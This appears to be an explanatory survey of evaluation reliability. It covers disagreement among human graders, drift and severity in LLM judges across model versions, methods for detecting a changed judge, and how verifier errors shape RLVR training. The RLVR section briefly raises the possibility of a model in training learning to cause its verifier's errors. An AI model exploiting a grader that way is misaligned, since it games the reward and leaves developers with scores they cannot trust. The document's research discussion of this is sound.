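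Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much agreement can improve with clearer instructions. They took one labeling task from each of 14 published political-science studies, and each independently labeled the same 100 texts per task. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. For one of the harder tasks, identifying texts about an adversary's domestic politics, they wrote fuller definitions and rules for mixed cases, and their agreement on the same texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

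The three had written the new rules themselves, so they may have shared an understanding that went beyond the text. But several language models, which had only the text, agreed with the three nearly as well as the three agreed with each other. Two of the weaker models did worse with the new rules, presumably because longer instructions are harder to follow.

Experts sometimes disagree because the question is incomplete or unclear. When a HealthBench conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. That would raise a disagreement rate of 20 percent to 39 percent. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing facts to the conversation could therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, because this factor explains only about 3 percent of the variation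 in disagreement. Differences in how harshly physicians grade account for just 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Most of the rest is specific to the case, and we can't tell from the data how much of that comes from careless mistakes.

Experts can still disagree after careful preparation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), mental health experts rated a chatbot's replies after a 90-minute calibration session. On the handling of boundaries, one expert gave 92 percent of the replies a 2, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. The paper attributes this to different views about what an AI must disclaim. A rubric could spell out the required disclaimers, and the two experts might then give similar scores. But whoever wrote it would have picked a side in a professional dispute, and nobody could tell from the scores that the experts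 had disagreed.

### One policy or a record of views

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that designers should decide in advance what they want from their graders. The prescriptive approach binds every grader to one written policy, whatever they think of it. Under the descriptive approach, graders use their own judgment and the designer keeps all of their opinions.

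A social media company needs the prescriptive approach because its moderators have to enforce the company's rules rather than their own. Facebook's rules were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. A researcher who wants to know which groups find a post offensive needs the descriptive approach.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

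| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given a short definition disagreed about as much as people giving their personal opinion, and over the same posts. Many rubric criteria are no longer than that definition, so a designer who writes such a criterion may think it binds the graders when they are still mostly using their own judgment.

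People can evidently follow a detailed policy, whether or not it is right. Someone has to write the policy and train people to use it, and it will still have gaps, but outsiders can read it and object to it.

The descriptive approach has different drawbacks. Getting a fair picture of a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. And since no opinion counts as wrong, the designer can't easily tell an unusual view from a mistake.

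They mainly criticize datasets in which vague instructions leave people to their own opinions and the designer then reduces those opinions to one label. The resulting labels neither follow a consistent policy nor show the range of opinion.

### When two labels are both defensible

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) argues that some items have more than one correct label. For example, when asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, an American may say no, taking it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know the word as a wartime slur and say yes. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in later work. A person's response set is the set of labels they find reasonable for an item, which here might be both yes and no.

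Most labeling tasks make people choose one label, and this can change which LLM judge looks best. Suppose that people label 100 comments as toxic or not, and that 30 of the comments could reasonably go either way. Forced to choose, most people give the writer the benefit of the doubt. The numbers are made up:

| Comments | Number | Forced label | Response set | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
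| Clearly fine | 60 | No | No | No | No |
| Clearly toxic | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could go either way | 30 | No | Yes or no | No | Yes |
| Agreement with forced labels | | | | 90% | 70% |
| Agreement with response sets | | | | 90% | 100% |

With forced labels, A scores 20 points higher than B because it happens to resolve doubtful cases the way people do, even though it never flags anything and so misses all ten clearly toxic comments. With response sets, both judges get credit on the doubtful comments, and B wins because it is right about all the others.

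Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, express the problem as a formula for each item:

forced labels = F × E × θ

Here θ describes which response sets people would give if they read carefully, E describes their slips, and F describes how they choose when more than one label seems right. A designer who sees only the forced labels can't recover θ, even if nobody slips. For example, 60 percent of people might label a comment toxic because they think it can only be toxic, while the rest think it can only be fine. The same split could arise if everyone thinks the comment could be either and leans slightly toward toxic.

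To see how much this matters, they compared five judges on an existing set of toxicity labels. They measured how often each judge's decision to allow or remove a comment would match the decision implied by people's labels. The original graders had not given response sets, and one of their options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers therefore had to assume how often someone who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic".

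If the answer is 30 percent of the time, the usual method picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matches 55 percent of the decisions. Mistral Small would have matched 84 percent, so the chosen judge does about a third worse. But if the answer is 20 percent or less, Sonnet is the best of the five. At zero, Sonnet matches 61 percent of the decisions and Mistral Small only 6. This shows that the choice of judge can depend on something nobody measured, but it is weak evidence about how large the effect usually is. Using response sets didn't solve the problem by itself, since at zero one of the response-set measures picked Mistral Small.

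The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. In its tests, judges chosen by the usual method were as much as 31 percent worse than those chosen with response sets.

Response sets also make it harder to tell judges apart. In the example, every judge gets 30 points for the doubtful comments whatever it answers, so only the other 70 comments affect the comparison. If people accept both labels too readily, even a bad judge will look good. For yes-or-no questions, a fix that needs fewer ratings is to add "maybe" and tell people to use it when both answers are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

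### Contested items and the judge's score

Judges also look better or worse depending on how many contested items a test contains. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), professional writers wrote everyday dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe, and language models wrote alternative versions of individual turns. Five people compared each version with the writer's in content and style, and decided whether it was a reasonable thing to say. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

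The researchers then checked how often an LLM judge that answered yes or no matched the most common human label:

| Agreement among the five people | Judge | Judge that also explains |
|---|---|---|
| Two chose the winning label | 0.755 | 0.72 |
| Three or four chose it | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All five chose it | 0.93 | 0.92 |

(Two votes can't win a yes-or-no vote among five people, so the top row presumably comes from a scale with more options.)

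Some of the improvement comes from easy items, since people agreed most on the random replies and reworded copies of the writer's own turn that the researchers had included. But the pattern still matters for comparing judges, because a judge's score depends on the share of unanimous items in the test. A judge that is right on 93 percent of unanimous items and 80 percent of the others would score about 90 percent if three quarters of the items were unanimous, and 83 percent if only a quarter were. Reporting accuracy on unanimous items separately would avoid this problem.

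Language models disagree with each other too. Oesterling and colleagues had five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models) label chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the replies. The dataset comes without detailed labeling guidelines, and current models with a written policy might agree more. Still, a developer who used one of these models to label training data would have got a noticeably different dataset from another.

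### Does it matter whom the designer asks?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared how crowd workers and screened experts chose the better of two model answers. Two graders from each group labeled every item. On 2,885 items, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd workers picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these items, and on another 14 percent one pair called a tie while the other picked a winner.

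Some of this disagreement would happen even if experts and crowd workers had the same views. When people are equally likely to prefer either answer, two pairs that each agree internally will contradict each other half the time. Comparing two pairs of experts would show how much of the 9.2 percent is due to expertise. The two experts on an item disagreed with each other about half the time. Software maintainers also disagree, and they rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had already merged.

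Both pools nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying on this, because switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about two points, which is enough to reorder models with similar win rates. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, the chance that at least one would change places would be 86 percent, and with twenty it would be nearly certain.

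The choice of pool also affects how often LLM judges agree with people. Three open-weight judges agreed with the crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more than with the experts. A developer who reports that a judge agrees with people 80 percent of the time should therefore say who those people were.

In a small expert panel, one person's judgment can change the result. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which three academic urologists read transcripts of 124 consultations and decided which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. They used the same guidelines but reached only slight to fair agreement, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

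### For and against a majority label

The best argument for a majority label is that it removes individual graders' slips. If an item has a right answer and each of five graders independently finds it 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. Some label is also necessary, because a chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it, and a vote at least gives each grader equal weight.

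A majority vote works only if most graders tend to be right. If each of the five graders is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right just 32 percent of the time, so adding graders makes the label worse. Graders could easily be this unreliable on errors that are hard to spot. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical text, the first round of graders mostly marked passages as free of errors, while medical experts and fact checkers mostly marked errors. The two groups labeled different parts of the data, so the contrast may partly reflect which passages the experts received. But when it takes medical knowledge to notice an error, one expert with a good source is more useful than several extra votes.

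The strongest objection to using majority labels on questions of value is that the same people can be outvoted every time. If 60 percent of graders always take one view and 40 percent the other, the majority label will reflect the first view on every item. In DICES, most demographic groups judged some replies unsafe that the overall majority had called safe.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding those groups' rules to the majority's. The added rules can only make more replies count as unsafe, so the most cautious group would decide each case. People who prefer an answer to a refusal would then be the ones overruled every time. No method of combining labels avoids choosing between these groups. A developer that needs one label should make that choice in a written policy, where people can criticize it, rather than leave it to whichever graders it hires.

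### Using disagreement to find what needs review

A designer who keeps the individual labels can use them to decide what to review. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* separates questions of fact from questions of judgment about an AI-written medical note. If clinicians disagree about whether the note preserved an emergency instruction, someone should check and correct the label, because that is a question of fact. Disagreement about whether the note is complete enough is worth keeping, since that is a matter of judgment.

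*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) applied the first approach to customer-service conversations from τ²-bench. People judged, among other things, whether the agent had handled the request correctly and followed the policy, without seeing any automated scores. They disagreed about 62 conversations, settled all of them in a meeting by going back to the evidence, and published the original labels. This procedure works well when the records contain the answer, but it can't settle a case like the airline loophole, which the policy doesn't cover, unless the people in the meeting make up a rule.

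Having several people label everything is expensive, but models can help find the items that need it. Nakamura and colleagues also ran 13 models on their political texts and measured how much they disagreed:

disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of models that answer yes, so the result is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the result averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts on which they disagreed. A value of 0.25 corresponds to about two dissenting models out of 13.

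The surface features of a case predict disagreement among physicians much less well. Borgohain and Mariathas tried features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion. Given one case that had divided physicians and one that hadn't, their model would pick out the divided one only 58 percent of the time.

Models can also all make the same mistake, so people should check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

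Some items will remain contested after review. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range of scores instead of forcing a label on them. Suppose graders are sure about 85 of a model's 100 replies and pass 60 of them, while the other 15 could reasonably pass or fail. The model's score is then between 60 and 75 percent. A second model with a range of 78 to 84 percent is better however the contested replies are judged, but one with a range of 70 to 80 percent might not be. The range is reliable only if the verdicts on the clear replies are, and if most replies are contested, it will be too wide to rank models.

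## How much do scores change when the AI judge changes?

Human experts often disagree with each other. An LLM judge can also disagree with its own earlier scores, even when the output and the rubric stay the same. This can happen in three ways:

- Random variation between calls. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same judge can give the same answer a 7 and then an 8. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the best of 12 judges departed from their own most common rating about a quarter of the time.
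- A silent change behind one model name. The provider may update the model or the software that runs it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, warn that providers can update or retire models without notice.
- An announced replacement, as when a developer switches its judge from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5.

Judge drift includes silent changes to the judge and announced replacements, but not random variation. Most of the evidence is about replacements, because researchers can run both the old and new judges on the same outputs.

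### Twelve judges, 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), the most thorough audit, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English ones, at least three times each. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, a Brazilian exam scored from 0 to 1,000.

The AI judges differed widely in severity, which is a grader's tendency to score the same outputs lower or higher than other graders do. On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The human scores came from online essay-correction platforms and may not be very reliable, but the spread doesn't depend on them because all the judges graded the same essays. On the English essays, the most lenient and most severe AI judges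 differed in average severity by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, compared with about 1 percent for two trained people.

All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 was at 0.50 and Sonnet 4.6 at 0.53, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them.

Correlation can't detect severity because it subtracts each grader's own average before comparing the scores:

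r = average of (human score − human average) × (judge score − judge average) / (human SD × judge SD)

Suppose people give three essays 500, 650 and 800, and a judge scores each one 189 points lower: 311, 461 and 611. The differences between the essays stay the same, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. But with a pass mark of 600, the people pass two essays and the judge passes one. In Sunkavalli's data, 56 percent of all the essays had human scores above that mark but were failed by one severe judge, Amazon's Nova Lite.

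Severity matters less if the scores are only used to rank essays. Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judge agreed best with people, and found no change larger than chance would produce, though the test could only have detected large changes.

Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted severity in all five cases that Sunkavalli tested:

| Old judge | New judge | Average change in score |
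|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

Scores don't move in a consistent direction when the judge changes, even within the Sonnet line. A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well.

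In four of the five cases, a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements also changed clearly, although Sunkavalli had expected these shifts to leave the usual agreement statistics unchanged. A developer who tracks this version of kappa may therefore notice that something has changed, but not whether the new judge is stricter or more lenient.

All the judges ran through one cloud service, so some of each shift in scores may come from the service's software rather than the model. Sunkavalli had every judge re-grade 12 fixed essays at three points in the study to check for unannounced changes, and found none. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 partway through, so that model never graded the English essays.

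### Why averaging doesn't help

It seems natural to call the judge several times and average the scores. A judge's score can be split into four parts:

score = quality of the essay + severity + the judge's reaction to this essay + random error

Averaging repeated calls to a judge reduces only the random error. Based on Sunkavalli's estimates, that error has a standard deviation of about 43 points for a typical judge, and averaging nine calls would cut it to 14. Sonnet 4.6's scores would still be 189 points too low. Averaging also wouldn't remove the variation in how a judge responds to particular essays, which has a standard deviation of about 59 points. Turning off random word choice changed each judge's severity by at most 9 points, so it doesn't help either.

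Taking a majority vote among AI judges removes errors only if the votes are fairly independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that errors from repeated calls to the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, which makes five votes little better than one. For the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy on a set of adversarial comparisons rose from 46.3 percent with one call to 48.2 percent with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent.

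### Sub-scores that move together

A judge that gives an essay a high score for its strong argument may also score its poor grammar too generously, an effect called halo. Sunkavalli measured halo by checking whether a judge's sub-scores were still correlated after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's overall quality and the judge's severity.

When the AI judges and two people graded the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the person who showed the most. In an earlier comparison, the judges seemed to show at least as much halo as trained people, but the judges graded Portuguese essays and the people graded English ones. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on the essays and the statistical model.

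Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect for a group of cheaper judges. That could help a teacher who wants to know what a student should work on. The result doesn't show that the total score becomes more accurate, and RAND found that splitting up a rubric often made totals worse.

### Newer models as paper reviewers

The judges in the essay audit are no longer current. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) tested twenty newer models in November 2026 on papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, before the conference had decided which to accept. Reviewers rate a paper from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favors acceptance.

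On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favored accepting 62 percent and Opus 5.5 only 10 percent. Opus 5.5 moved 95 papers from accept to reject and none the other way. Neither share is close to that of the conference's human reviewers, who gave a 3 or 4 in about 24 percent of all initial reviews. The share fell similarly for Gemini on 60 papers, from 68 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. But in five of eleven steps from one generation to the next, the share moved by 12 points or less.

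The two Opus versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger. On another 57 papers, their estimates of each paper's percentile had a correlation of 0.73, while their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. The acceptance rates differed this much partly because the models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a modest change in severity is enough to flip a paper's verdict.

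Telling the judges that about 30 percent of papers are accepted didn't fix this. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12 percent, and Opus 4.6 went up to 92 percent.

Guo then removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate the other's text. Replacing Opus 4.6's criticisms with Opus 5.5's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, so much of the change comes from the criticisms, before the judge picks a score. Opus 5.5 lists a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model found support in the paper for 83 percent of Opus 5.5's points and 87 percent of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 may be stricter because it reads more thoroughly, in which case its lower scores aren't necessarily errors. ICLR announces its decisions on December 16, and Guo has registered a test of whether the two versions predict them equally well.

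If a conference instead accepts the 30 percent of papers that a version rates highest, the two Opus versions agree on about 46 of 56 papers, up from 32 with the raw ratings. But this didn't clearly bring either version closer to the human reviewers.

### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, argue that an average shift can hide very different problems. They write a judge's score for an output x as:

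score(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of x on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight it gives each one. The constant b moves all scores up or down, and g turns the total into a number on the scale. A new version can change the origin (b), the order (w) or the resolution (g). With made-up scores for four research proposals, the three failures look like this:

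| Proposal | Old judge | Origin moved | Order changed | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Repair | | Subtract 1 | Rescore everything with one judge | Don't use the new judge |

When a new judge ranks outputs in a different order, no formula can convert the old scores into the new ones, because the old scores don't contain information about how the order would change. For example, if every old score is 6, a formula can only turn them all into the same new number.

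Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open models, with the exact weights frozen so that nothing could change silently. The judges scored proposals based on machine-learning conference papers. The pairs failed in different ways:

- Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly a change of origin.
- Gemma 4 was on average only slightly stricter than Gemma 3, and the difference could be chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers liked least and 0.43 more lenient on those they liked most.
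- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score.

Switching from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was probably an improvement, even at the expense of consistency. Of the six judges, Gemma 4's scores correlated best with the human reviewers' soundness ratings, at 0.59 compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. But newer models aren't always better judges. Yang and colleagues compared successive MiniMax releases and found that none reliably improved accuracy over the one before.

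Reading a few of Mistral's reviews would not have revealed the problem. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed proposals than for the sound ones. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, and the scores didn't collapse when the model judged code. A developer could try a different prompt, but should check the new scores before using them.

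Real changes don't fit into just one class. Zhang and Yang count the order as changed when two versions' scores agree less with each other than each version's scores agree with its own on a second run. All three pairs, including the Qwen pair, meet that test. Correcting Qwen's average is enough to compare group averages, but anyone selecting the best proposals would have to rescore them.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

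Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to monitor its chatbot and the average score starts to fall. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these explanations with an anchor set, a fixed set of old outputs that people have already scored. The current judge regularly re-grades some of them. A decline in the chatbot can't affect the anchors, because they never change. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on these outputs grows, the judge has changed.

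It is hard to tell whether a change in scores is more than noise. If a company runs an ordinary statistical test after every new score, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, testing this way raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's method instead works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The balance starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor after each anchor. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, so the balance has no tendency to grow, and:

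chance of the balance ever reaching T ≤ 1 / T

Each of the five sub-scores has two balances, one for bets that the judge has become stricter and one for bets that it has become more lenient, making ten in total. Raising an alarm when any balance reaches 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10 percent, however long the monitoring continues. If a changed judge made a balance grow by 5 percent per anchor, the alarm would go off after 95 anchors. With one anchor for every five ordinary outputs, that would take 475 ordinary outputs.

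A separate alarm goes off when scores on the chatbot's new outputs fall. If the anchor alarm goes off before this one, or within a set number of outputs after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. If only the chatbot alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the chatbot.

Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through. With 200 anchors, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. This was a fairly easy test, because the new judge was more lenient and the chatbot alarm responds only to falling scores. Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test, and the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. The method can be misleading with too few anchors. With 50 anchors, re-graded a quarter as often, it attributed a simulated change in the judge to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

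If the chatbot and the judge both change, the method usually attributes the change in scores to the judge alone, so the company has to recalibrate before it can see the chatbot's decline. The human scores can also go out of date. If an anchor answer of "274" for the number of Saturn's moons was scored as correct, a judge updated with a newer count will appear to have drifted.

### Twenty essays or two hundred calls

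Sunkavalli tested a simpler check for announced replacements of a judge. The old and new versions each grade the same 20 essays three times, and a statistical test compares their average scores. The check needs no human scores, and a developer who saved the old judge's scores needs 60 new calls. It would detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus versions takes about 100 essays.

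The check looks only at the average, so it could easily miss a change like Gemma's. Zhang and Yang's audit takes about 200 calls and uses proposals already known to be sound or flawed. It checks whether the new judge still tells these apart, then whether the order has changed, then whether enough verdicts have flipped to require calibration. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing data from their three pairs, so other models are a fairer test. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit correctly called for calibration but understated the problem. On the audit set, 12.5 percent of accept-or-reject verdicts changed, compared with 33 percent on a larger set. Calibration reduced the 33 percent to 19.

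A sensible arrangement would be to run the 20-essay check on a schedule and the larger audit whenever the developer plans to change judges.

Calibration requires human scores. The simplest method is to have the judge grade some human-scored essays, then subtract its average error from all its later scores. With 100 such essays, Sunkavalli reduced the typical error of the 12 judges from 191 points to 160, and just 10 essays were enough for most of that reduction. For Nova Lite, the share of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark fell from 57 to 26 percent, which is still far too high to let the judge alone decide who passes.

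### Would an answer key reduce drift?

An answer key plausibly reduces how much scores change between successive versions of a judge, because it leaves the judge less to decide. If the key is "285" and the reply is "285 moons", a strict version and a lenient one should both pass it. But none of these studies measured this effect. Their judges graded essays, papers, research proposals, chatbot replies and summaries, not short factual answers with a key.

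The closest evidence compares different models as judges, not successive versions of one model. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better of two answers. Giving the judges a reference answer written by GPT-4o raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6 to 81.4 percent. When judges agree more, replacing one with another should change the results less.

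Zhang and Yang came close to a direct test when they gave both versions of the judge the same list of facts about each proposal. The gap between the versions barely changed, and irrelevant facts had about the same effect. A list of the proposal's defects seemed to narrow the gap for the Qwen pair but not for Mistral. Neither list specified what score to give, so these results provide little evidence about answer keys.

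A key may not always help. Kumar and colleagues found that a key can make a judge less accurate when several answers are acceptable, and Lee and colleagues found that judges often fail to follow a key that conflicts with what they learned in training.

A direct test would take little effort. Researchers could have two versions of a judge grade the same factual answers, with and without the answer key, and count how many verdicts change between versions in each condition. They should also run each version twice, because some verdicts would change even between runs of the same version.

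## What do grading errors do when a model is trained on an answer key?

A model in training learns from its verifier's wrong verdicts as well as the correct ones. The harm from wrong verdicts depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the errors.

### One round of training

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In each round, the model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores each one against the key, and the training algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average.

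Suppose the policy writes eight answers and four are correct. If the verifier makes no mistakes, GRPO's formula gives each correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If the verifier instead rejects one correct answer because of its formatting, the three accepted answers get about +1.29, and the rejected one gets −0.77, the same as the wrong answers. Correct answers still have a higher average advantage than wrong ones (+0.77 against −0.77), so this round still pushes the policy in the right direction, but less strongly.

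### How random errors weaken the signal

We can calculate this weakening if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let a be the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − b, and a wrong answer earns a. The gap between them is:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. When J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

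Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured both error rates for a rule checker and a language model on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. The language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

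GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is therefore J divided by that standard deviation, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?*. For large groups of answers, this gives:

| | Perfect verifier | Rule checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Advantage gap when half the answers are correct | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
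| Advantage gap when a tenth are correct | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| Share of rewarded answers that are correct, when a tenth of all answers are | 100% | 100% | 22% |

On the harder question, most of the answers the language model rewards are wrong. Training still favors correct answers, because each is more likely to earn a reward than a wrong answer. But the gap is only 31 percent of what it would be with a perfect verifier, so false acceptances do more damage on hard questions than you would expect from J alone.

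Experiments are consistent with this. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad's tests on programming problems, a model trained with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 percent when most grading errors were false rejections and 14.6 percent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 percent when there were no errors.

### Slower learning or a worse model?

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not how well it eventually performs. In their mathematical model, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero when J is positive, stays constant when J is 0, and grows toward 100 percent when J is negative. In their experiments, a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, also went from improving to getting worse as J fell below 0.

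The difference in speed can be large, though. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. With such rejections, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about 10 times as much total training, instead of about 3 times. Few developers would train for that long, so in practice a model that learns more slowly often ends up worse.

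Many training setups also penalize the policy for moving too far from the original model. Gupta and Joshi point out that the policy then settles at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training wouldn't close the gap.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power makes up for random grading errors. In two small Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school math, the accuracy gap persisted even when the models generated many more answers per question. This suggests that more computing power may not make up for a poor verifier, though it doesn't quite refute Rad's theory, which is about training for longer.

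### How much random error can a model take?

In the best-known experiment, a model learned nearly as well with many reversed rewards as with none. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed every reward on a random 40 percent of them, giving a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 percent to a peak of 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent for training without errors. Both error rates were 0.4, so J was only 0.2. When they reversed half of the rewards, J was 0 and training failed, as the theory predicts.

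The result may reflect the model more than the training. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using common reasoning phrases and never checked its answers. Its score peaked at 70.21 percent, then fell because the reasoning became so long that the model ran out of space before giving an answer. If a model can reach 70 percent without having its answers checked, reaching 72 percent with many wrong rewards is less impressive than it looks.

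Gupta and Joshi describe how random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, while Llama 3.1-8B could do so in only 3.8 percent. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

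Other models tolerate much less:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiments when only 30 percent of questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4, twice what Qwen had coped with.
- In a study that used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for leaving the original model, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The loss depended strongly on the model, and part of it may have come from the training setup.

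The harm also depends on how errors are distributed within a group. Lv and colleagues thought that reversing individual rewards would do little harm, so they reversed the rewards for every answer to a question. But a later study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that reversing 10 percent of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15 percent of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. One likely reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer receives the same reward. For example, if all eight answers in a group are correct, rejecting all eight has no effect, but rejecting just one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, which trains the policy to avoid a correct answer.

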